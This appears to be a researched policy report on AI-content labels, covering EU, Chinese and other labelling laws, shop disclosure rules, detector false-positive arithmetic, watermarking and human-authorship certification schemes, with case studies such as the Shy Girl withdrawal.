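An AI label helps buyers judge quality only to the extent that AI work is worse than other work and buyers can't judge quality more directly. AI books on Amazon are worse on average, but the averages exaggerate what a label would add, because most of the readership gap that Reimers and Waldfogel found reflects differences between authors. A reader would learn more from an author's record than from the label. First-time authors have no record, so the label may be more useful for their books.

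Labels can also change how carefully people shop. Suppose every item in the catalogue costs 6, and a buyer can learn an item's quality by reading a sample, which takes time worth 1 to her. If she reads the sample, she buys the item only if it is good.

| Item she is considering | Average gain if she buys unread | Average gain if she reads the sample first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any item, without labels | −1.4 | 0.6 |
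| Unlabelled item, when AI items have labels | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Item with an AI label | −3.6 | −0.4 |

Without labels, the buyer reads every sample. With labels, she skips the samples, buys items made without AI, and ignores the rest. She is better off, but the 10 poor items made without AI now sell as well as the good ones. The 20 good AI items, which she would have found by reading samples, no longer sell.

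Bilancini and Boncinelli found this kind of harm in a more general model. When a compulsory label leads buyers to stop inspecting, profits fall for sellers of good products and can rise for sellers of poor ones. If sellers can enter and leave the market, average quality doesn't improve either. The economists suggest that labels on food free of genetically modified ingredients may have had a similar effect, because shoppers who took the label as a sign of healthiness may have rewarded makers of unhealthy food that qualified. The problem arises only if buyers could have judged quality for themselves, which they can rarely do with credence goods such as tax advice.

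However, some buyers care about a product's origin for its own sake, so an accurate label is valuable to them even if it doesn't indicate quality. A reader may want a novel written by a person, just as a diner may want free-range eggs even if they taste the same as other eggs. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that without labels, people tended to credit the pictures they liked to human artists, whatever their source. Some people who buy art they like may therefore be paying for AI-generated work in the belief that a person made it. The study recorded no purchases, so it cannot show whether they would pay less if they knew.

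### The dispute over what labels should state

Supporters of compulsory AI labels can argue that a fall in trust is sometimes the label's purpose. In the catalogue, the price of AI items should fall from 4.6 to 2.4 because buyers were overpaying. Opponents can reply that in many of the experiments, people rated identical work lower when it was labelled as AI. The 565 people who saw the same paintings under different labels were not correcting a mistake about the paintings. Both points can hold in the same market if the label exposes slop but also penalizes careful AI users more than the quality of their work justifies.

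ITIF, a US technology think tank, opposes compulsory labels in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024), particularly labels that rely on watermarks. It argues that policymakers should build trust in digital content as a whole instead of singling out AI. But a general increase in trust does little to help a shopper choose between two guidebooks by unknown authors, and may lead the shopper to trust a fake one more.

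Graded labels state how much AI a seller used and for what. They could therefore separate professionals from novices even when both use AI, which the plain label that Zou, Shi and Wu support cannot do. According to *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), researchers who found that people doubted headlines labelled "AI-generated" attributed this to readers wrongly assuming that an AI had produced everything without supervision. A label such as "a journalist wrote this and used AI to check the spelling" would prevent that misunderstanding. In *More Than Saying "It's AI"*, Le, Khan and colleagues found that people who thought an advertisement clearly explained the AI's role considered the creative process more credible and liked the advertisement more. In *The Cost of Transparency*, Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026) found that the more automation the wording suggested, the more it reduced an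 advertisement's perceived authenticity.

The reason a seller gives for using AI may matter too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment in which people responded better to AI news images when the publisher said it used them to protect somebody's privacy than when it said it used them to save money. Even with the privacy explanation, people trusted the organisation less than when it used photographs. Schilke and Reimann's results are less hopeful, because none of the wordings they tried removed the penalty.

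Sellers can also abuse grades more easily than a plain label. If "AI-assisted" reduces trust less than "AI-generated", a slop seller will choose "AI-assisted", and a shop that struggles to detect AI at all can hardly measure how much of it a seller used. The advertising industry has tried to avoid this by limiting when advertisers must disclose AI use. The Advertising Club's *AI Transparency Won't Build Trust Unless It Solves the Right Problem* describes a framework that the industry body IAB released in January 2026. The framework focuses on AI that could mislead people about authenticity, identity or what an advertisement represents, and does not automatically require disclosure for routine production work. This spares honest advertisers a needless penalty. It would do little about slop in a bookshop, because an AI-written guidebook with a real author's name may be worthless without misleading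 anyone about identity.

The third option is to label what buyers want to know. Toff and Simon found that adding a list of sources to AI-written news largely cancelled the loss of trust. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that labels warning of misleading content were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation than labels that said only that AI made the content. In Erlei's markets for expert advice, human experts could hand their decisions to a language model and choose whether it should serve their own profit or the common good. When customers could see that choice, the market worked much better, because they went to experts who had not set their models to serve only their own profit. The gains disappeared when experts could obscure the choice.

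Customers in that market learned something that directly affected the advice they would get. Supporters of AI labels can fairly reply that few products have a fact as useful and as easy to check. A shop can verify that a news story lists its sources or that a 3D model has no gaps in its surface. Readers disagree about whether a novel is moving, so a shop cannot certify that, but whether an AI wrote the novel is at least a question of fact.

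## What labelling laws and shop rules require

Most AI labelling laws in force at the end of 2026 are meant to prevent deception about where content comes from, not to regulate its quality. They therefore cover fake speeches and unchecked news more fully than bad books. In Europe and the United States, an AI-written novel can usually be sold without a label that shoppers can see, unless the shop has a stricter rule.

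### Hidden marks and visible labels in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that supply generative AI to put a machine-readable mark in the text, images, audio and video their systems produce, and to give people a way to detect it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

The Act also requires anyone who uses AI professionally to put a visible or audible label on deepfakes, meaning realistic AI images, audio or video that people could take for genuine, and on AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The hidden mark does not satisfy this duty. Private use is exempt, but the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* counts people who regularly earn money from their AI use as professionals. The Act therefore applies to self-published authors who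 sell regularly.

Most AI-generated texts still won't need a label. The European Commission's final guidelines (2026) give fantasy novels as an example of text outside the EU's labelling rule. Ordinary product descriptions and a consultant's advice to a client are also outside it. An AI-generated, self-published book on climate change needs a label if no competent person has reviewed it. By the same reasoning, an AI-written book on diets for diabetics probably needs one, while a guide to the restaurants of Rome probably does not.

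The exemption for reviewed text is the closest Article 50 comes to dealing with quality. To qualify, someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance and at least check the facts, and a named person or company must take editorial responsibility. A spelling check is not enough, and any substantial AI rewriting after the review cancels the exemption. A publisher can avoid the label by doing work that improves the book, but readers can't see that the review took place, because a checked AI book looks the same as a book that never needed a label.

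Some goods don't need even the hidden mark. The Commission excludes source code, so an app's maker need not reveal that AI wrote the program. It also excludes the digital meshes that make up 3D models like those on CGTrader. The Act doesn't apply to text published before 2 August 2026 either. By Reimers and Waldfogel's figures, Amazon gained roughly 1.6 million ebooks with AI text in 2025, and these can stay on sale unlabelled whatever their subject.

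These gaps could mislead readers who have heard that Europe now requires AI labels. Like the buyers in the catalogue example who took a missing label to mean human work, they may assume that a person wrote an unlabelled novel and pay too much for it.

### When a product photograph needs a label

The EU is stricter about pictures of goods. The Commission treats an AI image of a product as a deepfake if it could mislead shoppers about the product's appearance, characteristics or use, for example by making it look better than it is. A picture of a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape is not a deepfake if it shows the car accurately. A seller who generates a picture of a lamp before making any lamps must therefore label the picture if the real lamp will look noticeably different.

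A label does not make a misleading advertisement legal. EU consumer law already forbids traders to mislead buyers about a product's main characteristics, with or without AI. The law firm Reed Smith says that leaving out an AI disclosure could itself count as a misleading omission. For product photographs, the older law protects buyers from poor goods more directly than the new labelling rules do, because it concerns the product rather than the software used to make the image.

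### China's labels follow the file

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, apply to AI-made text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. AI services must put a hidden label in each file's metadata (the descriptive information stored with the content) that names the service and gives a reference number. They must also add a visible label where the public is likely to be confused, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*.

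Platforms that publish other people's content must check for the hidden label and show users one of three notices:

- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-made, the notice states this as a fact.
- If only the uploader declares it, the notice states that the content may be AI-made.
- If the platform finds other traces of AI, the notice describes the content as suspected AI material.

China's labelling Measures require anyone who posts AI content to declare it, with no exception for fiction or for text that an editor has checked. A writer who posts an AI novel on a Chinese fiction site therefore has to disclose it, and readers should see a notice. The Measures leave penalties to other laws.

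Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* translates early results published in February 2026 by Yu Yonghe, who heads a technology bureau at China's internet regulator. In four months, AI services had labelled more than 150 billion items, while platforms such as Douyin and Weibo had added notices to more than 220 million. Most AI output is never posted, so the gap between these figures doesn't show how many people evade the rules. An official survey a month after the rules began found that 76.4% of internet users had noticed more labels and 60% thought they helped. Yu gives no figures on how much AI content still lacks a label or on what people buy.

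Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that the authorities also deleted more than 5.61 million items and penalised over 49,000 accounts in one stage of a national campaign against false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), from the news agency 香港中通社 (Hong Kong China News Agency), gives a figure more directly related to labels. It reports that the authorities penalised 13,421 accounts in a crackdown on false information without AI labels. That crackdown targeted content that was false as well as unlabelled, so it would not have covered a low-quality but harmless AI novel.

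### Laws in the United States and elsewhere in Asia

California's AI Transparency Act covers only the largest AI services and leaves out text. A 2025 amendment delayed its start to 2 August 2026. From 2027, the amendment also requires large social networks, search engines and similar platforms to show users any data on a file's origin, but this duty does not apply to shops as such. A narrower New York law, in force since June 2026, covers advertisements that feature realistic people who do not exist.

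South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The act applies to companies that offer AI services, not to writers who only use them. India's rules, in force since February 2026, cover realistic pictures, sound and video on online platforms.

| Law | Who must act | AI-written novel | AI photograph that flatters a product | Penalty |
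| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | AI companies and professional users | Hidden mark | Hidden mark and visible label | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| China | AI companies, platforms and users | Visible notice when posted on a platform | Visible notice when posted on a platform | Set by other laws |
| California | AI companies with over 1 million monthly users | None | Hidden mark | $5,000 per violation per day |
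| New York | Advertisers | None | Visible notice if it shows an invented person | $1,000, then $5,000 |
| South Korea | Companies offering AI services | Mark from the AI company only | Mark from the AI company only | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| India | AI tools, platforms and users | None | Visible label if it shows a realistic person or event | Platforms can lose legal protection for users' posts |

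Of these six, only China's rules would normally require a notice that readers of an AI novel would see. A flattering product photograph is more likely to need one, but in New York and India that depends on what else is in the picture. If a New York shopper saw a picture of an AI-generated model wearing a real dress, the notice would disclose that the model isn't real, but not whether the dress will last.

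### What shops tell their customers

Shops can go further than the law, and their rules differ mainly in who decides that something is AI-made and what happens next.

| Platform | How it identifies AI work | What customers see | Other consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's Kindle store | Authors declare it | Nothing | Amazon can remove books that break its rules |
| Steam (games) | Developers declare it | A statement on the game's page | Valve, which owns Steam, checks games against the statement |
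| Deezer (music) | Deezer's own detector | A tag on the album | No place in automatic recommendations |
| Spotify (music) | Artists can declare it through their distributors | A note in the song's credits | None for honest disclosure |
| Bandcamp (music) | Reports from users and its own review | No label, because it bans such music | Removal |

Since September 2023, Amazon has required authors to declare AI-generated text, pictures and translations. Authors must declare text that AI wrote even if they edited it heavily afterwards, but need not mention AI that only corrected or improved their own writing. Amazon does not show these declarations to shoppers, so they cannot help shoppers separate good books from bad, though Amazon could use them in ranking. Amazon also limited authors to three new titles a day. This limit stops only the most extreme production, because an author could still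 upload 456 titles, the number Reimers and Waldfogel found under one name, in 152 days.

Steam's AI label is closer to a graded one because it shows players a description of how the developer used AI. In July 2025, the consultancy Totally Human Media counted 7,818 games with such a description, about 7% of the catalogue and nearly a fifth of that year's releases. Many developers evidently disclose their use of AI even though many players dislike it, but the count can't include those who used AI without disclosing it. In January 2026, Valve clarified that disclosure is meant to cover content players will see or hear, not tools that make developers more efficient. A game with AI-written code can therefore carry no notice, even if that code has many bugs.

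Deezer tags AI-generated tracks itself instead of relying on uploaders to disclose them. It also stops recommending those tracks, which shows how a platform can use an AI label against congestion. In November 2025, Deezer reported that about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks arrived each day, 34% of all new music, but drew only around 0.5% of listening. Up to 70% of that listening was fraudulent, generated by programs to collect royalties. The small share of listening doesn't show that listeners reject labelled music, because Deezer doesn't recommend these tracks and they compete with decades of older music.

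Spotify has concentrated on uploaders' conduct. In September 2025, it announced that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in a year, including some made without AI, and would filter out mass uploads and duplicates. Slop does damage through volume as well as poor quality, so a rule against mass uploading may hurt slop sellers more than an AI label would, and it doesn't affect a musician who uses AI for one careful album.

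In January 2026, Bandcamp announced a ban on music made wholly or in substantial part by AI, and said it may remove music it suspects of breaking the rule. A ban gives buyers the simplest message, that everything on the site is human work. But it also excludes good AI music and makes each mistaken accusation more harmful to the musician.

### Why self-declaration is weak

Most of these rules rely on sellers to disclose AI use, which lowers their sales, so the penalty for hiding it has to be large enough to deter them. The EU caps fines for small businesses at €15 million or 3% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower, so an author with a turnover of €20,000 would face a fine of at most €600. In the model by Wu and colleagues, a penalty of about a quarter of what a human-made item earns was enough to stop creators from hiding AI use, and 3% is far below that. The author would lose much more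 if a shop closed their account.

National authorities do most of the enforcing in the EU. Anyone may complain to them, but they have only just begun work. According to *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), Poland's AI office started work on 28 October 2026 and was the first such national body in the EU to be fully set up. Common technical standards for the marks were still being prepared in December.

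In the meantime, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, which makes it easier to show that they comply. The European Commission says 266 organisations had signed it by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the part on marking AI output and 219 the part on visible labels, so 56 had signed both. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI are among those that signed the part on marking. Signatories have only promised to follow the code, and the Commission has not yet reported how often the marks are still there when a buyer sees the product.

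### What a 1% error rate does to honest authors

A shop that doesn't trust sellers' declarations can run an AI detector on their work. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human work, a shop that checks 100,000 human-made titles will accuse 1,000 honest authors, assuming one title each.

How far the shop can trust a detector's flag also depends on how much AI work the shop receives. Suppose the detector catches 90% of AI titles.

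| AI titles among the uploads | AI titles flagged | Human titles flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 53% |
| 20,000 | 18,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

Most accusations would be false in a shop with little slop, and nearly all would be correct in a shop full of it, but 1,000 honest authors would be wrongly accused in either case. Amazon gained about 1.45 million ebooks without detected AI text in 2025, so a 1% error rate there would mean about 14,500 wrongly flagged books a year.

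Good detectors probably do better than this, as Pangram's results on older ebooks suggest, but even a low error rate adds up for a productive writer. If a writer has 20 books, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance that at least one gets flagged is 18%. The errors may not be independent, because a writer whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could trigger the detector repeatedly. Closing an account after one flag deters slop sellers well, but a single false flag would then end an honest writer's sales through that shop.

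China's system limits this harm by letting a platform call content "suspected" AI material instead of treating the detector's result as proof. It is also less demanding, since Yu notes that platforms don't have to run detectors. A shop could likewise use a flag only to decide which books a person should examine. If 20,000 of the uploads were AI titles, staff would have to examine 19,000 books, which would take 9,500 hours at half an hour each.

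### How hidden marks get lost

Marks added when the AI produces the content should cause fewer false accusations, because the detector checks for a deliberate signal. The simplest marks are stored in the file's metadata. China chose this method because many smaller sites lack the skill to handle anything more complex, but the mark disappears when someone takes a screenshot or copies text into a new document. A watermark is harder to lose because it is a pattern in the content itself. The EU's code generally calls for AI companies to combine several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

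A common way to watermark text is to use a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves, then have the AI choose from one half slightly more often. About 50% of the words in ordinary writing come from that half. If the share in watermarked text is 60%, a 200-word product description would have about 120 of these words instead of 100. If the seller rewrites half of the description, the expected count falls to 110. Human writing would reach that count by chance about one time in eleven, so a shop could not fairly accuse a seller on that evidence.

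Removing a watermark from a novel is much harder. In 80,000 words, human writing should contain about 40,000 preferred words, and the count would very rarely differ from that by more than 500. A marked novel has 48,000. Even if the seller replaced nine words in ten and left the mark in the rest intact, about 40,800 would remain, still far too many to be chance. Real rewriting removes more of the mark than this, because in many schemes the preferred half depends on the preceding words. Even so, watermarks should work better for whole books than for the short descriptions used to sell them.

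The shop must also be able to read every AI company's mark. Companies have started to cooperate on this. Google has been working with Apple, NVIDIA, OpenAI and others as it develops tools such as its SynthID watermark (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its Claude models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts reject claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

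A determined slop seller can avoid all of this by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and alter, on a private computer with the watermark switched off. China bans tools that remove labels, but a shop abroad cannot tell from an unmarked manuscript whether a person or such a model wrote it, so it has to rely on a detector or the author's word.

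## Signals of quality that do not depend on an AI label

A shop that can't tell which manuscripts AI wrote can still make bad ones unprofitable to sell. Spence's condition is that a signal of quality must cost sellers of bad work more than they gain from it. Someone also has to check the signal, and most checks keep out some honest sellers.

### Upload fees and paid returns

In Birchall's *Businesses are declaring war on AI slop* (2026), Dan Conway, head of the UK's Publishers Association, argues that people would produce less slop if they could not make money from it. Listing a book on Amazon is nearly free, so charging a fee for each upload is an obvious first step.

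A good book might earn its author 4 on each of 200 sales, or 800, while a slop title might earn 2 on each of 5 sales, or 10. An upload fee of 50 would deter the slop and leave the good book's author with 750. But a sound guide to a rare breed of sheep might earn 4 on each of only 10 sales, or 40, so the fee would deter its author too. A fee of 20 would deter only the slop, if the shop knew enough about earnings to set it at that level.

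Some AI books would earn enough to cover either fee. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a report that an author known as Coral Hart released more than 200 romance novels in one year and sold about 50,000 copies. That is roughly 250 copies per title, or $500 at $2 per sale. A fee high enough to deter Hart would also deter publication of the typical book ranked 1,000th in its category and month. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that such a book sells 57 copies in five years, so it would earn $228 at $4 per sale.

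A limit on new titles might affect Hart more, but only if the shop counts people instead of pen names. She released only about ten novels that year under each of her 21 names. Amazon's limit of three new titles a day would not have restricted her even under a single name. A tighter limit could reduce the number of AI-generated books without affecting most authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that, among 385 authors who kept releasing books with substantial AI text after their first, the most prolific quarter produced 60.5% of the later ones.

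Refunds work differently because the buyer checks the quality. A refund alone hardly deters a slop seller, who spent almost nothing on the title and loses only the sale. The shop could also charge the seller for each return. The table uses invented return rates to compare an upload fee of 50 with refunds plus a charge of 2 per return.

| Title | Sales | Returns | Earnings now | With upload fee | With refunds and charge |
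| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good book | 200 | 10 | 800 | 750 | 740 |
| Niche book | 10 | 1 | 40 | −10 | 34 |
| Slop title | 5 | 3 | 10 | −40 | −2 |
| Popular AI novel | 250 | 50 | 500 | 450 | 300 |

The charge stops the slop title but not the niche book or the popular AI novel. The novel should probably stay on sale, since four in five of its buyers kept it.

Refunds have their own problems. Some people will finish a good book and return it anyway, which hurts writers of short books most. Kindle Unlimited subscribers pay nothing for an individual book, so there is nothing to refund. A reader of bad tax advice may never learn that she should ask for her money back. One reader who commented on countercraft's *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel* describes returning books that were obviously AI-made, but a single comment can't show how common such returns are.

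### Reviews and recommendations

Favourable reviews are a costly signal of quality when faking them is expensive, because good sellers get them for free and poor sellers have to fake them. Often, though, faking them isn't expensive. Locus' *Cait Corrain Controversy* (2023) reports that the publisher Del Rey dropped Cait Corrain's debut novel in 2023 after other writers accused her of using fake Goodreads accounts to praise her own book and attack those of rivals. AI can now write fake reviews too.

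Accepting reviews only from buyers raises the cost of a fake review by less than the purchase price, because the seller gets part of that price back. If a slop title sells for 3 and the seller gets 2 back, each fake purchase costs 1. Twenty fake reviews then cost 20, and the seller profits if they attract more than ten real buyers.

Genuine reviews help only after somebody has risked buying first, and a good average star rating can hide suspicions of AI use, as it did for *The ChatGPT Millionaire*. Professional critics read books before publication, but they can use AI too. The University of Melbourne's *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review* describes one such case.

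Curation, in which an editor or a shop chooses what to promote, shifts the work of checking quality away from buyers. Literary agents do this for publishers, and they too now receive a lot of AI-generated text. The novelist Lincoln Michel, who writes countercraft, has heard that agents are turning down authors whose covering letters are obviously AI-written, even when the book seems not to be. This saves agents time, but a covering letter is weak evidence about a novel, and Michel understands why a writer might use AI for a letter but never for a book.

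### Certificates of human authorship

A certificate of human authorship lets sellers advertise that their work is human-written, whereas an AI label makes sellers disclose something that many buyers dislike. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, launched its "Human Authored" mark for members in January 2025. In March 2026, it opened the scheme to anyone with a book published in the United States. By then, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026).

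Every applicant for the Authors Guild's Human Authored certification signs an agreement that people wrote the text, apart from minor help such as spell-checking. Applicants who are not Guild members also prove their identity to an outside company and pay $10 per title. Each title gets a number in a public database. According to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, nobody tests the text, because the Guild knows of no truly reliable way to do so.

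The $10 fee would wipe out the slop title's earnings in the example, and the Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, thinks scammers will seldom go to the trouble. Authors also need special permission to certify more than ten titles a year. However, honest authors pay the same fee, and only the legal risk is greater for authors who lie, since they could face claims for breach of contract, trademark infringement and consumer fraud.

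Suppose the mark adds $500 to an AI novel's earnings, and a court would order an author who lied to pay $200,000. An author would lose money on average by lying if the chance of losing such a case is above one in 400. Rasenberger puts the possible liability at hundreds of thousands of dollars, but she says that a lawsuit costs at least six figures and that the Guild has no fund for litigation. The Guild might also struggle to prove its case without a reliable test for AI text.

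Jane Friedman, who reports on the business of publishing, calls certification without independent checks "not meaningful" in *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*. She worries less about scammers than about established authors who are not entirely honest. After talking to small presses that had run their authors' manuscripts through the AI detector Pangram, she guessed that 25 to 50% of books, particularly non-fiction, contained some AI text. Her guess rests on only a few conversations, but the manuscripts came from authors who had contracts and reputations to protect.

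Rasenberger replied that most authors are honest and much of the economy relies on promises backed by law. According to the Guild's FAQ, no publisher independently verifies an author's promises before signing a contract.

Rival schemes check different things:

| Scheme | What it examines | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human Authored | The author's identity and signed promise | Nobody tests the text |
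| Verify My Writing | The text, using Pangram; a score of 95 out of 100 earns the seal | It inherits the detector's mistakes |
| Books by People | A publisher's editorial practices and some sample titles | Most titles go unexamined |
| Authortegrity (as planned) | The text, using software and then a person | Work can qualify if only half of it is human |

Esme Dennys, co-founder of the British company Books by People, said in Publishers Weekly's *Frankfurt Book Fair 2025 Identity Stamps* (2025) that the company rejected AI detectors as too easy to fool. Geek Native's *Can an Organic Literature stamp save human authors from the AI flood?* reports that the company plans annual spot checks. It certifies whole publishers, so it offers little to authors who publish their own books.

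PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal 'No AI' Logo is On* (2026) cites a BBC count of at least eight initiatives to create such a logo. Some let people download a badge with little or no verification, according to Digital Watch's *Human made labels emerge as industries react to AI expansion*. This could produce a lemons effect among the badges. If readers can't tell a strict badge from a lax one, they will trust both equally, and authors will have no reason to pay for the strict one. The consumer group Which? has a similar worry that misleading environmental claims could erode public trust.

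False assurances do occur.

### Whether readers pay more for the mark

Friedman knows of no study showing that certification raises a book's market value, and she finds that publishers are in no hurry to certify. The founder of Verify My Writing told her that writers buy its seal out of pride and to set themselves apart. Friedman's copyeditor, who reads a lot of fiction on Kindle Unlimited, said she would value a reliable signal of human authorship. Nobody knows how many readers feel the same way or what they would pay for such a signal.

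Experiments in which AI labels lower people's opinion of a work don't establish whether a human-written mark increases sales. Readers may penalise a book labelled as using AI without paying extra for one marked as human-written, especially if they already assumed a human wrote it. A bookshop could test this by showing the mark to a randomly chosen half of its customers and comparing sales. If each sale earns $4, three extra sales would cover a $10 certificate, so even a very small effect would be worthwhile.

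Readers would be seriously mistaken at present to assume that AI wrote every book without a certification mark, as some authors fear they will. Even if all 5,000 certified titles had come out in 2025, they would be only about one in 290 of that year's new ebooks without detected AI text.

The mark also certifies origin, not quality. In the flooded catalogue, all 10 poor items made without AI could carry it, but none of the 20 good AI items could. A human-written book can even contain AI's mistakes. Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026) reports that readers of Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* found citations and quotations that chatbots had invented or that appeared to be fabricated. The Guild's rules permit AI for research, so a book with such errors might still qualify if a person had written nearly all of its text.

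The meaning of "human" can change. The Authors Guild's certification terms once allowed authors to use AI for brainstorming and outlining without restriction. After some authors objected, the Guild responded with *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*, and in its FAQ it now accepts such use only "at a very high level". Using AI to develop characters and plot is against the spirit of the scheme. A reader who cares about this would have to know which version of the terms an author signed.

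### Records of how a work was made

A certificate would mean more if the author could back it with a record of the work. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops a standard for such records for images and video. A camera or editing program attaches a signed statement of what it did and a digital fingerprint of the file, so any later change to the file can be detected. Someone selling a lamp could use this to show that the picture was taken with a camera. The record can't show that the lamp works, and it can be lost as easily as other metadata.

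Text is harder to verify. Amlet, a company in Milan, registers books with a date and a code that software calculates from their content. This can show that a text existed by a certain day, which helps in a dispute over who had it first. It doesn't show whether a person wrote the text, because an AI-written novel can be registered just as easily.

A software developer who commented on Friedman's article proposes recording the writing process instead, since people can fake drafts. An honest author would produce the record just by working. Someone with an 80,000-word AI novel would have to retype it, which takes about 33 hours at 40 words a minute. That is far too long for a title that earns 10, so the record meets Spence's condition, at least until someone writes a program that imitates human typing.

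For now, authors suspected of using AI usually have only ordinary drafts and notes as evidence, and these have not been enough. In July 2026, Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Texas, lost a two-book deal reported at $2.4 million, days after his first crime novel attracted bids from 14 publishers. His agents said they could no longer authenticate how the manuscript had developed, according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026). Falade says the story and voice are his own and that he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) points out that nobody said a machine had written the book. However, his agents indicated that parts of his account had changed.

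Kathryn O'Connor Mertens lost her agent in November after the AI detector Pangram flagged her first novel, *Wild Horse Country*. According to the agent's letter, which Kathleen Schmidt reposted, Mertens had shown the agent eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plans. *An AI Detector Cost a Debut Novelist Her Agent* (Foster, 2026) reports that two other detectors did not flag the novel. Mertens denies using AI (*Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, The Bookseller).

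Pangram aims for no more than one false accusation in 10,000, and Foster gives a figure of one in 24,000 for its latest version. If these rates hold for novels, a flag is much stronger evidence than a set of drafts, which AI can also produce. But the rare author who is wrongly flagged would then have almost no way to clear her name.

File records can also raise doubts without settling them. The Canadian publisher Boréal dropped the prize-winning novelist Thélyson Orélien after an outside analysis found AI-related markers in some of his files, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026). Boréal said it could not establish exactly how he had used AI.

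### Shy Girl

A publisher's name on a book can save readers from having to investigate the book themselves. The publisher sells hundreds of titles and expects to sell more, so releasing a bad one should hurt its business. The horror novel *Shy Girl* is the best-documented test so far of how reliable this signal is.

Mia Ballard self-published the novel, which is about a woman who agrees to live as a rich man's pet to have her debts cancelled, in February 2025. Early reviews were good, and the book collected thousands of Goodreads ratings before many readers began to suspect AI use, according to The Washington Times (2026). Hachette's British arm published its own edition in November. By then or soon after, readers were sharing their suspicions on Reddit, and a nearly three-hour YouTube review of the book, labeled AI slop in the title, eventually drew 1.2 million views.

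Hachette still planned an American edition for spring 2026. In March, The New York Times presented it with evidence of AI use, and a day later Hachette cancelled that edition and withdrew the British one, which had sold about 1,800 copies. Hachette said it had reviewed the text at length. A test by Max Spero, a founder of Pangram, had suggested that 78% of the text was AI-generated, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books*. The Times's own analysis found gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and too many lists of three.

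Ballard denies using AI. She says an acquaintance who edited the self-published version used it without her knowledge, and that she is taking legal action. Michel replies that authors are responsible for edits they accept. Thad McIlroy, a publishing consultant, defends her in part, complaining in Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) that Hachette cancelled her book without giving her a chance to defend herself publicly.

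Hachette's safeguards resembled Amazon's. It required original work and asked authors to disclose any AI use. Michel, who says he has no inside knowledge, suspects that Hachette did little editing, because publishers rarely rework a book that is already selling and want to reach its buyers before interest fades. McIlroy finds it hard to believe that nobody at Hachette had seen the online discussion, since online interest is publishers' main reason to buy a self-published book. If he is right, Hachette knew of the doubts and went ahead with the book.

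A publisher may have a sound business reason not to check whether its books are AI-written. Suppose a proper check costs 500 per book, a scandal costs 50,000, and one acquired book in 200 is secretly AI-written. Without checks, the publisher loses an average of 250 per book to scandals, so checking isn't worth it. If the share rises to one in 50, the average loss is 1,000 and checking pays. The publisher's guarantee should therefore become more reliable as slop spreads, but some readers will buy bad books before publishers start checking.

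The guarantee also depends on how much a scandal would hurt the publisher, which has less to lose with readers if its name means little to them. Michel thinks readers barely notice which company published a novel, although authors and reviewers do. But readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung knew the paper by name and turned to it when they doubted the news. Copyright may have mattered more to Hachette than its reputation with readers. The University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) notes that US law protects only work with a human author, so the company might have been unable to stop others from copying the book.

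*Shy Girl* does not show that publishers' guarantees are worthless. The book reached Hachette by the route with the least editing, and we can't tell from one scandal how many AI manuscripts publishers turn away. Hachette gave up the sales once the evidence was public, which an anonymous seller would have had little reason to do. But unpaid readers and a newspaper did the checking that buyers might have expected the publisher to do.

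A brand can also form around AI fiction. Eight books with substantial AI text, all sold under one author name, grossed $1.7 million in a year before Amazon's share, the most of any such name. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that prolific AI pen names may build loyal followings, although they have no data on this. Readers who return to such a name presumably like the books, so they know roughly what to expect from the next one, even if they don't know who wrote it.

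### The cost to newcomers

Most of these remedies favour established people. A famous author can afford a fee, has reviews and a publisher, and can point to books published before ChatGPT. Michel fears that agents and editors flooded with submissions will rely more on personal connections, and that authors will hesitate to recommend strangers' books.

Even a modest upload fee can keep out a good new author, because she doesn't know how her book will sell. Suppose one first novel in 20 earns 800 and the rest earn nothing. The average is 40, so a fee of 50 would deter all 20 authors, including the one whose book would have earned 800.

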